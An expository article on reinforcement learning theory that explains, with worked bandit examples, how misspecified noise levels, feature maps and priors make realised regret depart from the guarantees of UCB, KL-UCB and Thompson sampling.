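# Misspecification in reinforcement learning theory: why regret guarantees and realised performance come apart

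## What a regret guarantee promises and which settings it depends on

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the learner, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its later actions to collect more total reward. Engineers use such learners to choose advertisements, recommend films and control robots.

A typical theorem in reinforcement learning theory bounds how much reward a particular algorithm can lose while it learns, or how many interactions it needs before it performs well. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, such as that the noise in the rewards stays below some level or that the rewards are a linear function of known features. Very often, the quantities in these conditions are also inputs to the algorithm that a person must set before the run starts. Everything the person sets makes up the algorithm's configuration.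 When the configuration does not match the problem, the algorithm's actual performance can differ from what the bound guarantees.

### Regret in a problem with two arms

The simplest reinforcement learning problem is the bandit. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees the reward of that arm only. In an example with two arms, arm A gives an average reward of 0.9 and arm B gives 0.4. Each reward also includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single reward from B beats a single reward from A about 36% of the time. The learner doesn't know the averages, and the run lasts 1,000 rounds.

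A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy here is to play A every time, which earns 900 on average. A learner that plays B in 200 rounds gives up 200 × 0.5 = 100, which is its regret. The 0.5 difference between the two averages is arm B's gap, written Δ. In any bandit with finitely many arms, you can calculate the regret by multiplying each inferior arm's gap by the number of times it is played, then adding the results.

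This measure, called pseudo-regret, uses the arms' averages and ignores the luck of individual payments, which is why theorists like it. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, point out that counting actual payments would add a term of order √T after T rounds. In the example, the noise in the total payment has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, which is nearly a third of a regret of 100.

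The learner's regret varies from run to run because its choices depend on noisy rewards. Suppose a crude learner plays each arm once and then always plays whichever gave the higher reward. With probability 0.64 it settles on A, and its regret for the whole run is 0.5, from the single trial of B. With probability 0.36 it settles on B, and its regret is 499.5. The expected regret, which is the average over many runs, is about 181. The realised regret, which is the regret of one actual run, is never close to 181 for this learner, so the expected regret describes it poorly.

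Less crude learners show the same split. Pacchiano and colleagues plotted ten independent runs of a standard bandit algorithm against their average and found that the runs differed widely. They explain that a learner exploring too little for its environment either gets lucky and converges quickly or gets stuck with an inferior choice. A bound on expected regret therefore doesn't guarantee low regret in any single run. Other theorems bound the realised regret of a single run with a stated probability, such as 99%.

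### States, values and the missing number

A bandit model leaves out the effect of an action on later states, which a Markov decision process (MDP) includes. In chess, for example, a move usually brings no immediate reward, but it changes the position and therefore the value of later moves. In the episodic version that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) describe in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the learner starts in some state and takes H actions before the next episode begins. After each action it receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy now assigns an action to every state, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode. The regret is the optimal value minus the value of the policy the learner used, summed over the K episodes. A bandit is the special case with one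 state and episodes of one step.

Regret can be calculated in a simulator, where the arms' mean rewards, such as 0.9 and 0.4, are written into the program, but not in a real run, where they are unknown. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) defines regret after n episodes as n·v* minus the summed values of the policies used, where v* is the value of an optimal policy. The rewards received give a noisy estimate of the sum, but the run provides no comparable estimate of v*, because finding an optimal policy is the task itself. A learner that has averaged a reward of 0.8 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of about 100 if the best arm's mean reward is 0.9 and about zero if that mean is 0.8, though the record of rewards can look the same in both cases.

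Differences in regret are easier to estimate than regret itself. If two configurations each run for 1,000 rounds on the same problem, the term 1,000·v* appears in both regrets and cancels, leaving the difference in reward, apart from noise. Selectors, which switch between configurations during a run, depend on being able to tell which configuration does better. This comparison doesn't show how far either configuration is from the optimum.

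Regret also counts every mistake made during learning, but someone who trains a policy before deploying it may only want to know how much training it needs. Sample complexity measures this. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual sample complexity guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ, after a stated number of episodes, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is within a chosen accuracy α of the optimum.

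A regret bound implies a bound of this kind. If the regret after K episodes is at most C√K, then the policies used fall short of the optimum by at most C/√K on average, and so does a policy drawn at random from them, in expectation. C²/α² episodes are enough to bring this shortfall down to α. For an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Chi and colleagues report an algorithm for which C² is SAH³, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, SAH³ is 40,000. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total reward in an episode is at most 10, and coming within 1 of the optimum takes on the order of 40,000 episodes. Coming within one half takes four times as many.

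### Deriving the bound for UCB

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, is the standard place to watch a regret guarantee come about. For every arm it computes an optimistic estimate of the average reward, called the index, and it plays the arm with the highest index. After n plays of an arm, the index is

sample mean + σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The second term is the width of a confidence interval. It shrinks as the arm is played more, so an arm can have a high index either because it has given high rewards or because the learner has hardly tried it. The user supplies δ, the small probability that a single interval misses the arm's true mean, and σ, the noise level, which measures how widely rewards scatter. Kandasamy's university lecture slides *Stochastic Bandits*, which include a full proof, assume that rewards are "σ-sub-Gaussian", meaning that large deviations are at most as likely as under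 a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They also assume that σ is known.

The proof begins with the intervals. Write σ₀ for the true noise level and w for the width. For an arm with n independent samples, the probability that the sample mean falls short of the true mean by more than w is at most exp(−n·w²/(2σ₀²)). Putting in the width from the index turns this into

δ^(σ²/σ₀²).

If σ equals the true noise level σ₀, the exponent is 1 and the interval misses with probability at most δ. If σ is larger, the interval misses less often. If σ is smaller, the exponent is below 1 and the proof no longer guarantees that bound. Only this step requires σ to be at least σ₀, and the noise does not appear in the rest of the argument.

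The inequality holds only for a number of plays n fixed in advance, but here n is random, because the learner decides whether to play an arm again based on the arm's rewards so far. Kandasamy therefore requires the interval to hold for every possible number of plays at once, and adds up the risks of failure at each number. In the example, with 1,000 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁶, the risk for one arm is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001. The proof uses one side of A's intervals and the opposite side of B's, so the total risk is at most 0.002.

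From here on, suppose that the intervals hold. The rest is arithmetic. Say that the learner has played B n times and now picks it again. It does so only if B's index is at least as high as A's. A's index is no lower than A's true average, since A's interval holds. B's index is at most B's true average plus two widths: the sample mean may overshoot by one width, and the index adds another. Therefore

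B's average + 2w ≥ A's average, or Δ ≤ 2σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Solving for n gives n ≤ 8σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ². Once B has been played that many times, its interval is too narrow to cover the gap, and the learner can pick it at most once more.

With σ = 1, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is about 13.8, and 8 × 13.8/0.25 gives about 442 plays of B, or 443 counting the last one. Each play adds 0.5 to the regret. If an interval fails, B might be played in all 1,000 rounds, but a 0.002 risk of failure adds only 2 plays on average. The expected regret is therefore at most a little over 222.

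The 222 is a ceiling on UCB's regret, so it doesn't show that UCB does worse than the crude learner, whose expected regret over the same 1,000 rounds was 181. The two figures also grow differently. Over 10,000 rounds, the crude learner's expected regret rises to about 1,809 because its bad runs stay bad. UCB's ceiling, with δ lowered to 10⁻⁸ to suit the longer run, rises to about 296.

Now let the user set σ to 2 while the true noise level stays at 1. All the intervals hold with room to spare, so the theorem still applies. The bound on plays contains σ², though, and it quadruples to about 1,768. The run has only 1,000 rounds. A theorem that limits arm B to 1,768 plays out of 1,000 is true and worth nothing. (UCB might still do tolerably well in such a run; the theorem just gives no reason to expect it.)

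The factor of four applies only to this form of the bound. Kandasamy also proves that, whatever the gaps are, the regret for K arms is at most 3K + σ√(96KT ln T). Here σ is not squared, so doubling it roughly doubles the bound. This version is weaker, however. For two arms with σ = 1 and averages between 0 and 1, it only falls below the trivial bound of T after about 1,400 rounds.

The constants also depend partly on the proof. Krishnamurthy's (2025) proof in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* has 128 where the derivation here has 8, because it requires the interval to shrink to a quarter of the gap and allows for a second error term. With the same σ, Δ and δ, this gives about 7,070 plays instead of 442. The increase comes from a more general proof with looser constants, not from a harder problem. Kandasamy shows that in the worst case every algorithm has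 regret of at least a constant times σ₀√(T(K − 1)), where σ₀ is the true noise level, so no choice of settings removes the dependence on it. In the upper bound, σ both describes the noise in the environment and configures the algorithm, and using one letter for both makes it easy to miss that the two values can differ.

The guarantee also depends on δ. The earlier value, δ = 10⁻⁶, was 1/T² for a run of T = 1,000 rounds. In a bound on expected regret, δ has to shrink as the run gets longer, because a failure can spoil all the remaining rounds. The shrinking δ makes the bound grow slowly, with ln T. A bound that only has to hold with a fixed probability can avoid this growth. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, show that a simple modification of UCB has constant regret with high probability.

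### What other guarantees take for granted

Krishnamurthy argues that the proof for UCB applies to a whole family of algorithms that act on optimistic estimates, because it depends on one condition, that the confidence intervals hold, and the rest is deterministic. His theorem covers problems with finitely many arms and leaves out, among others, bandits in which the gaps change with the context. Still, it suggests a good way to read a guarantee, which is to find the statement that the intervals (or their equivalent) contain the true values and list what that statement assumes.

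The regret guarantee for plain UCB depends on a setting for the noise level, σ. Rewards that always lie between 0 and 1 are σ-sub-Gaussian with σ = ½, whatever their distribution, so a user who is sure of that range does not have to guess σ. UCB-V estimates the variance from the rewards as they arrive, but it also needs to know their range in advance.

Linear bandits need more. When there are thousands of arms, learning each one separately is hopeless, so the designer describes every arm by a list of d numbers, its features, and assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ*. The function that produces the features is the feature map. The standard algorithm, OFUL, which comes from the paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, keeps a region of plausible weights and plays the arm that looks best under the most favourable weights in the region. The size of the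 region after t rounds, as Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, restate it, is at most

√(σ² d ln((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.

A person has to provide a value for every letter except t. σ is the noise level again, d is the number of features, L is an upper bound on the length of any arm's feature vector, and S is an upper bound on the length of θ*. λ is a regularisation constant that keeps the estimates stable early on. The user can compute L from the features but has to assume S, because nobody has seen the weights in θ*. If θ* is longer than S, or if the rewards are not a weighted sum of these features, the region may fail to contain the truth, and the proof then fails at the same step as UCB's would. The regret bound multiplies the size of the region by a further √d, so it grows roughly in proportion to the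 number of features, and adding features "to be safe" loosens it.

A related algorithm, GP-UCB, replaces the weighted sum with a smooth function. It requires a kernel, which specifies how similar the rewards of two arms should be, instead of a feature map. It also requires a bound on the size of the unknown function, measured in the kernel's norm.

In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities must be linear in features of state-action pairs. If this assumption holds, LSVI-UCB, the best-known algorithm for this setting, has regret of order H²√(d³K) over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Realizability is the requirement that the model class, the set of functions the algorithm can represent, contains the true function. Steier warns practitioners that taking features from an arbitrary deep neural network and then quoting the linear bound violates realizability and can produce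 false confidence. The bound requires the rewards and transition probabilities to be linear in the network's features. Training the network on some other objective doesn't ensure this, even though its last layer computes a weighted sum of those features. Some algorithms can work with a model class that doesn't contain the true function, but they need a bound on the misspecification level, which measures how far the class is from that function.

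Thompson sampling instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and updates it after each reward. In each round it draws one reward function from the updated distribution and plays the arm that is best under that draw. Its classic guarantees are for Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. This average can be low even if the algorithm performs terribly on a kind of problem to which the prior gives very little probability.

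Some algorithms also depend on the horizon, the planned length of the run. UCB uses it to set δ, and the linear algorithm in Kandasamy's slides takes it as an input. An unknown horizon is one of the milder problems, because standard techniques convert most such algorithms into ones that can stop at any time, at a small loss. Choosing m in explore-then-commit, which plays every arm m times and then stays with the apparent winner, is a more serious problem. For the two-armed example, the bound on the slides is about 45 when m = 50, far better than UCB's 222, but about 267 when m = 10. A good choice of m depends on the gap between the arms, and a user who knew the gap would already know much of what the learner has to find out.

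Some regret guarantees hold only when the run is long enough. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL* (Masoumian and Wright, 2024) studies MDPs without episodes and builds on an algorithm whose bound involves the span, a measure of how much the starting state matters in the long run. The algorithm needs an upper limit c on the span, and its guarantee holds only for runs of at least c⁵ rounds. A user who raises c from 10 to 20 to be safe therefore raises the minimum from 100,000 rounds to 3.2 million. Episodic MDPs can have similar thresholds. Chi and colleagues report that the UCBVI algorithm reaches the best possible order of regret only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 4 million for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

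Guarantees for algorithms that don't use confidence intervals also depend on settings. Q-learning estimates how much total reward each action in each state will bring, and its step size sets how far each new observation moves the estimate. According to Chi and colleagues, a theorem for Q-learning permits a constant step size of order (1 − γ)³α², where α is the desired accuracy and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If γ = 0.99, α = 1 and values run from 0 to 100, the step size is around one millionth, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the matching number of iterations is around 10⁸. A practitioner may be right to use a step size a thousand times larger because learning is faster, but the theorem then no longer applies to the run.

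A user can safely overestimate many of these inputs. Noise level, feature length, weight length and span are all upper limits, so setting them too high keeps the guarantee valid but makes the bound larger. The feature map and the prior have no equivalent safe choice, although adding features to an existing set can only bring its best approximation closer to the truth.

Afshar and Pacchiano argue in their introduction that guarantees often rest on assumptions and problem-specific constants that someone has to configure at deployment, so one should expect a guarantee to hold in practice only if the configuration is "consistent with the true nature of the problem instance". This is a sound rule for reading guarantees, but it is slightly too strong if taken literally. Setting σ to 2 when the noise level is 1 is inconsistent with the problem, yet it only makes the bound less useful. The bound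 holds when the configuration fits the problem. When it does not fit, the proof no longer applies, but performance may or may not suffer.

### Two meanings of "misspecified"

Afshar and Pacchiano call the failure of this fit misspecification, and the word needs care, because the literature uses it for two different things. (A reward function that expresses the wrong goal is a different fault from both, since a learner can keep to every bound while it maximises the wrong quantity.)

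In one sense, misspecification means that the model class does not contain the true function. For example, the rewards may not be quite linear in the features, so even the best choice of weights leaves an error. The misspecification level ε is the largest gap between the true function and its best approximation in the class. It depends on both the problem and the class, and is fixed before learning starts. Realizability means that ε is zero.

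The other use of "misspecified" describes a learner's regret record. In the 2020 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues, each learner comes with a candidate regret bound, which is a function of the number of rounds it has played. The learner is presumed to satisfy this bound but may not. It is well-specified if its regret stays within the bound throughout the run, and misspecified if its regret exceeds the bound at any point. Masoumian and Wright define the terms in almost the same way.

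Whether a learner is well-specified in this sense depends on its candidate bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed the number of rounds n, so a learner with the candidate bound n is always well-specified, even if it picks the worst arm every time. A good learner is misspecified if its candidate bound is too low. The labels also depend on chance, and Pacchiano and colleagues note that the set of well-specified learners is random. The crude learner from the two-armed example, with a candidate bound of 5√n, is well-specified in the 64% of runs where it settles on A and misspecified in the rest.

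An error in the model class can make a learner misspecified. The 2020 paper considers a linear bandit in which only the first few features matter and their number is unknown. A learner that uses too few features cannot represent the rewards and may settle on an inferior action for most situations. It then loses a fixed amount per round, while its candidate bound grows only with √n. If the bound is 10√n and the loss is 0.1 per round, the total loss exceeds the bound after 10,000 rounds. The learner therefore counts as well-specified in a run of 5,000 rounds, despite its wrong model, but not in a run of 50,000.

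Masoumian and Wright give an example from game theory in which a learner repeatedly plays the same game against an opponent who reacts to the last few moves. If the learner's states record fewer moves than the opponent remembers, no MDP on those states describes the opponent correctly, and the learner "might not be able to satisfy" its bound. Failure isn't certain because a wrong model can still rank the actions correctly, and regret stays low if the model's errors are small enough compared with the gaps between the actions' values.

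The bound can also fail when the model class is perfect. UCB with a handful of arms stores one average per arm, which can represent any set of mean rewards, so ε is zero. But UCB still needs a confidence width. Pacchiano and colleagues use this case in their 2023 paper, where the variance of the rewards is unknown and the learners are copies of UCB that differ only in the factor that scales the width. A copy with too small a factor can get stuck on an inferior arm and exceed any bound that grows with √n. If its candidate bound comes from the theorem, understating σ makes both the confidence intervals too narrow and the bound too low.

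## Working out what a wrong noise level or prior costs

When the noise setting σ is below the true noise level σ₀, the bound in UCB's proof on the chance that a single confidence interval misses rises from δ to δ^(σ²/σ₀²). If σ is half of σ₀, the exponent is 1/4, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ rises to 10^(−1.5), or about 0.03. Summing this over 1,000 possible numbers of plays, as the proof requires, gives about 32, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it is greater than 1.

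The 0.03 is an upper bound, and the actual probability is lower. With normally distributed rewards and δ = 10⁻⁶, the interval extends 5.26 standard errors from the sample mean if the assumed σ is correct, but only 2.63 if it is half the true value. The exact probability that the true mean lies beyond a given end of the interval rises from about 7 × 10⁻⁸ to about 0.004, a factor of nearly 60,000.

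When a confidence interval misses an arm's true mean, the effect on regret depends on which arm it is and whether later data correct the error. Fan and Glynn (2023) worked out the consequences for whole runs in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*. Their first result concerns learners whose settings are all correct.

### Heavy tails with correct settings

Fan and Glynn study algorithms whose expected regret matches a lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. The bound applies to every algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, T, on all problems in a given family. This excludes a learner that always plays the same arm. For an algorithm that meets the condition, the expected number of plays of an inferior arm is at least about ln T divided by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that arm's rewards and the best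 arm's. The KL divergence is the average evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one draw from the first distribution gives against the second. For normal rewards with the same variance σ² and means that differ by Δ, it equals Δ²/(2σ²), so the minimum is about 2σ² ln T/Δ². With σ = 1, Δ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the minimum is about 110 plays of the inferior arm.

Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB, both reach this minimum in the long run. For normal rewards, KL-UCB's index is the sample mean plus σ√(2 ln t/n), where t is the current round.

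Fan and Glynn prove that if an algorithm achieves the minimum expected regret, its regret exceeds x with a probability of about 1/x, for x anywhere from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The theorem determines the power of x but not the constants or logarithmic factors. This heavy tail barely affects expected regret, because a one-in-a-million chance of making a million wrong plays adds only one wrong play to the average. It has a much larger effect on the spread, since the average squared regret grows at least nearly in proportion to T, while the square of the expected regret grows only as (ln T)².

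The tail could not be much heavier while expected regret stays of order ln T. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of regret of order T by a term of order (ln T)/T, and these algorithms come close to that bound.

The 1/x tail holds for normal rewards and for other continuous families whose lower tail is thin enough. Yes-or-no rewards give a somewhat lighter tail. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the probability falls like x^(−1.36). The exponent approaches −1 as the gap between the success rates shrinks, so some problems with yes-or-no rewards also have a tail close to 1/x.

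Nearly all the large losses start when the best arm, A, gives a few unusually low rewards in its first plays. Its index drops below arm B's true average, and the learner switches to B. The learner then gets almost no new data about A, so the underestimate persists. About ln T unusually low rewards from A are enough to produce regret of order T, and the probability of that shrinks like a power of T. An overestimate of B, by contrast, corrects itself because the learner keeps playing B. It could last only if B gave unusually high rewards over a fixed fraction of the run, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with T.

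Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with large regret, the sample mean of the inferior arm, B, is close to its true value. The log of such a run would therefore contain a good estimate for B and a poor estimate for A based on very few plays.

### Setting the noise level too low

Setting σ too low makes these runs more frequent. If an algorithm assumes normal rewards with variance σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the number of wrong plays exceeds x with probability about x^(−σ²/σ₀²). The exponent contains the same ratio as a single interval's failure probability, δ^(σ²/σ₀²), because KL-UCB's index corresponds to δ = 1/t, which makes that probability t^(−σ²/σ₀²).

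Summing these probabilities over x up to T gives the expected number of wrong plays. When σ is right, the sum of 1/x gives the usual ln T. When σ₀ is larger than σ, the sum grows like T^(1−σ²/σ₀²), and Fan and Glynn prove a lower bound on expected regret that grows almost that fast. In their more general theorem, only the best arm's variance matters when there are two arms, so a noisy inferior arm does not cause this faster growth. The result also holds for Thompson sampling designed for normal rewards with variance σ².

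If σ₀ = 2σ, the power is 3/4. At T = 10⁶ that gives 10^4.5, or about 32,000 wrong plays, compared with 110 under the correct setting. But the formula drops all constants, so the 32,000 shows only the order of growth and isn't a forecast.

A direct calculation for the two-armed example gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the learner assumes a noise level σ of 1, the true level is 2, and A's first reward is below −4.86. Even after a million rounds, A's index is then still below B's true average of 0.4, so the learner never tries A again. Such a reward is 2.88 standard deviations below A's average of 0.9 and has a probability of about 0.002, so it adds about 2,000 wrong plays on average. Bad luck over the next few plays of A adds a few thousand more. If the true noise level were 1, the same reward would be 5.76 standard deviations below the average and would add only about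 0.004 wrong plays.

Fan and Glynn warn that the "slightest degree of mis-specification" can rule out logarithmic expected regret. This is true of growth rates, but a slight error may never matter in practice. If the true variance is 10% above the setting, the power is 1/11, and T^(1/11) does not overtake ln T until T is past 10¹⁷ (again ignoring constants). Halving the standard deviation has a much larger effect, as the calculation shows.

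Fan and Glynn simulated two arms with normal rewards, averaging 0.1 and 0, and an algorithm that assumes a variance of 1. The true variance, σ₀², ran from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5. They measured how often the learner spent at least 80% of its rounds on the inferior arm, and in each case the probability approached the predicted power, T^(−1/σ₀²). The formula does not include the gap between the arms' averages, so it suits these simulations, where the gap of 0.1 is small compared with the noise. With a gap of 0.5, as in the calculation above, the formula overstates the damage at a million rounds.

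### Rewards that depend on earlier rewards

Even with the correct variance, an algorithm can have heavy-tailed regret if successive rewards from an arm are correlated. Fan and Glynn consider arms where each reward keeps a fraction β of the previous reward's deviation from the average and adds fresh noise. If the user sets the variance of individual rewards correctly but the algorithm treats the rewards as independent, the tail of the regret distribution is at least as heavy as x^(−(1−β)/(1+β)).

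The exponent comes from the variance of the sample mean. With many correlated rewards, this variance is about (1+β)/(1−β) times its value for independent rewards, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this increase. For β = 0.6 the factor is 4, so the correlation does as much harm as setting σ to half its true value. In simulations with β between 0 and 0.9, the tail was about as heavy as this lower limit. The model assumes that an arm's rewards drift only when the learner plays it. This simplification matters in applications such as advertising, where an advertisement's popularity changes whether or not anyone shows it.

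Knowing the range of the rewards doesn't help here. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1 in 80% of plays and 0 otherwise, the second-best arm gives 1 in 70%, and the learner uses the version of KL-UCB for binary rewards. If the rewards are independent, the exponent is −1.34 and the expected regret is logarithmic. If the best arm instead gives 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0, its average is still 0.8, but the exponent becomes −0.58 and the expected regret grows roughly like T^0.42.

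### Extra exploration as a safety margin

To remedy this, Fan and Glynn make KL-UCB explore more by multiplying the logarithmic term in its index by 1+b, which for normal rewards widens the interval by a factor of √(1+b). With correct settings, the tail of the regret distribution then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)), and the expected number of wrong plays rises by a factor of 1+b. They also prove that any algorithm with such a tail on every problem in the family must make, in expectation, at least 1+b times the Lai–Robbins minimum number of wrong plays.

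For normal rewards, the remedy is equivalent to using a larger σ, because the new index is the old one with σ√(1+b) in place of σ. Expected regret stays logarithmic for all sub-Gaussian rewards with a noise level of up to σ√(1+b), so b = 3 covers a true noise level of twice the setting. In the example with a million rounds, b = 3 raises the expected number of wrong plays from about 110 to about 442, a small increase compared with the loss of several thousand it protects against. If the noise level really is 2σ, however, b = 3 only brings the tail back to 1/x, and no lighter.

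UCB in the original two-armed example already had some margin for underestimated noise. It used δ = 1/T², so its index contains 2 ln T where KL-UCB has ln t, and b is effectively 1. This is enough if the true variance is up to twice the assumed variance, but a noise level of 2σ makes the true variance four times the assumed one.

Fan and Glynn tested the remedy over 7,000 rounds with b = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the tail exponents approached −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75, as predicted. They also tried it on the drifting rewards, setting 1+b to 1.1 times (1+β)/(1−β), and got exponents slightly below −1.1, as intended. The simulation is the only evidence for that case, because the proof covers correlated rewards only if they take finitely many values and follow a Markov chain that is not too strongly correlated. Choosing b this way also requires knowing β.

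Overstating the noise level multiplies the regret by a constant, while understating it raises the regret to a power of T. In a long run it therefore makes sense to err on the high side. In a short run the constant may already be too much: over 1,000 rounds, b = 3 means about 221 wrong plays by the same formula, more than a fifth of the run. (A selector can instead try several exploration strengths during the run.)

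No algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret on every problem with light-tailed rewards without a limit on the noise. Ashutosh and colleagues proved in 2021, according to Fan and Glynn's summary, that logarithmic expected regret across a collection of problems requires restricting the class of reward distributions. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the algorithm needs an upper limit on the variance, and if that limit is wrong, the worst-case regret can grow as a power of T.

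The general form of the Lai–Robbins bound explains why. It divides ln T by the KL divergence between the inferior arm's distribution and the closest distribution in the class whose mean is higher than the best arm's. Without a limit on the variance, the class includes copies of arm B that give a huge reward once in a billion plays, enough to raise their mean above A's. Distinguishing such a copy from B would take an enormous amount of data. The divergence can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed multiple of ln T is enough. The reward range that UCB-V requires excludes these copies.

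Ashutosh and colleagues' result concerns the worst problem in a broad class and does not cover narrower families such as normal distributions. Fan and Glynn's results cover these narrower families and apply to each problem in them.

### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

Thompson sampling plays the arm that is best under a random draw from its posterior, so it plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. A bad prior can therefore make it play the best arm rarely from the first round, even without unlucky rewards.

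In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) study the smallest case, with two arms, two possible reward models, and a prior that gives the true model probability p. Thompson sampling's expected regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000 when p = 0.01 and 10 when p = 0.99. These upper bounds assume that no single reward favours one model over the other by more than a fixed factor. Liu and Li also prove lower bounds of the same order without this assumption.

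The lower bound for small p comes from a problem in which arm 2 has mean reward ½ under both models. Arm 1 has mean reward ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one, so only plays of arm 1 can distinguish the models. The learner at first plays arm 1 in a fraction p of the rounds. Liu and Li set Δ to 1/√(8pT). Detecting a difference of this size requires on the order of 1/Δ² = 8pT plays of arm 1, which would take about 8T rounds at the initial rate, but the run lasts only T rounds. With T = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the regret in this problem cannot exceed 354, and the proved minimum is about 4. The bound is therefore much more useful for understanding how regret scales with p than for estimating its size.

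Liu and Li's main tool also gives some reassurance about reasonable priors. They show that the inverse of the probability the learner currently assigns to the true model is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its present value. If the probability starts at 0.5, its inverse starts at 2 and has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 100, so the probability has at most a 2% chance of ever falling to 0.01.

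Most priors cover far more than two models. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling with a wrong prior to Thompson sampling with the right one, on problems drawn from the right one. Over H rounds, the expected total rewards differ by at most

2H² · TV · B.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. B is the largest possible spread between the arms' averages. With H = 20 rounds, TV = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 8, which is informative because the largest possible loss is 20. With H = 100, the bound is 200, twice the largest possible loss. At this TV, the bound is uninformative from 50 rounds onwards.

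H appears twice because a wrong prior can change the learner's choice in any of the H rounds, and after a changed choice the learner can lose up to B in each of H rounds. The average probability of a changed choice is at most 2·TV in each round. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct pairs of priors for which the loss comes close to H²·TV/2, so the bound needs both factors of H in general, although their construction requires many more arms than rounds.

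One variant of Thompson sampling draws k samples in each round and plays the arm with the highest value in any of them. It explores more than ordinary Thompson sampling, but its bound and its worst-case loss are both k times larger because its choices are more sensitive to small changes in the learner's beliefs. The safety margin that works for UCB does not work for this form of exploration.

A prior with the right averages can still hurt performance if it gets the correlations between arms wrong. In one simulation, the learner faced a series of problems with six arms and ten rounds each, and the arms formed two groups with highly correlated averages. One version learned the prior's averages from earlier problems but assumed that the arms were independent. Its performance levelled off well below that of a version that also learned the correlations.

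### Why the penalty for a wrong prior can persist

In many statistical problems, the prior matters less as data come in. A similar argument applies to long runs of Thompson sampling, where the learner should eventually find the truth if the prior gives it any positive probability. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this argument has little bearing on short runs, such as when a news site has only a few chances to recommend an article before a visitor leaves.

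A newer bound measures the error in the prior by KL divergence. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, consider K independent arms with rewards between 0 and 1. They show that the expected regret per round is at most

√(K ln K/(2T)) + √(K · KL/2),

where KL is the divergence between the true prior for one arm and the assumed one. The first term shrinks as the run gets longer, and the second does not contain T. With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and a divergence of 0.001, the terms are about 0.034 and 0.071, which allows a total regret of about 1,050. The second term follows from a short argument. On problems drawn from the assumed prior, the learner's prior is correct and the first term applies. Moving to problems drawn from the true prior can raise the expected regret per round by at most the total variation distance between the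 two, and the second term is an upper limit on that distance.

For the same 10,000 rounds, the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues would be far above the largest possible loss. The newer bound does not contradict their worst case, because its first term is above 1 when there are many more arms than rounds. However, the newer bound has a weakness: the KL divergence is infinite if the assumed prior gives zero probability to something that can happen under the true prior.

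Cai and colleagues give an example in which a constant loss per round persists. A safe arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of ½. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾ or ¼, which are equally likely under the true prior. The assumed prior gives the ¾ case a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. Thompson sampling plays the risky arm only when it draws the ¾ case. With one arm of each kind and 1,000 rounds, the chance that it ever plays the risky arm is at most 0.001. The learner therefore almost always stays with the safe arm and averages ½ per round, although in half of all problems the risky arm has a mean reward of ¾. The average loss is about 0.125 per round, and the learner gets no data that could correct the prior.

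This example doesn't contradict older theorems in which Thompson sampling's regret per round goes to zero, because those theorems fix the problem and the prior as the run gets longer, whereas the prior here gets worse as T grows. If the probability of the ¾ case were fixed at one in a million, the learner would at first try the risky arm about once in a million rounds. It would very probably find out the truth over a billion rounds, but almost certainly not over a thousand. Whether the learner is likely to find out the truth in a run of T rounds therefore depends on how the prior probability of the truth compares with 1/T.

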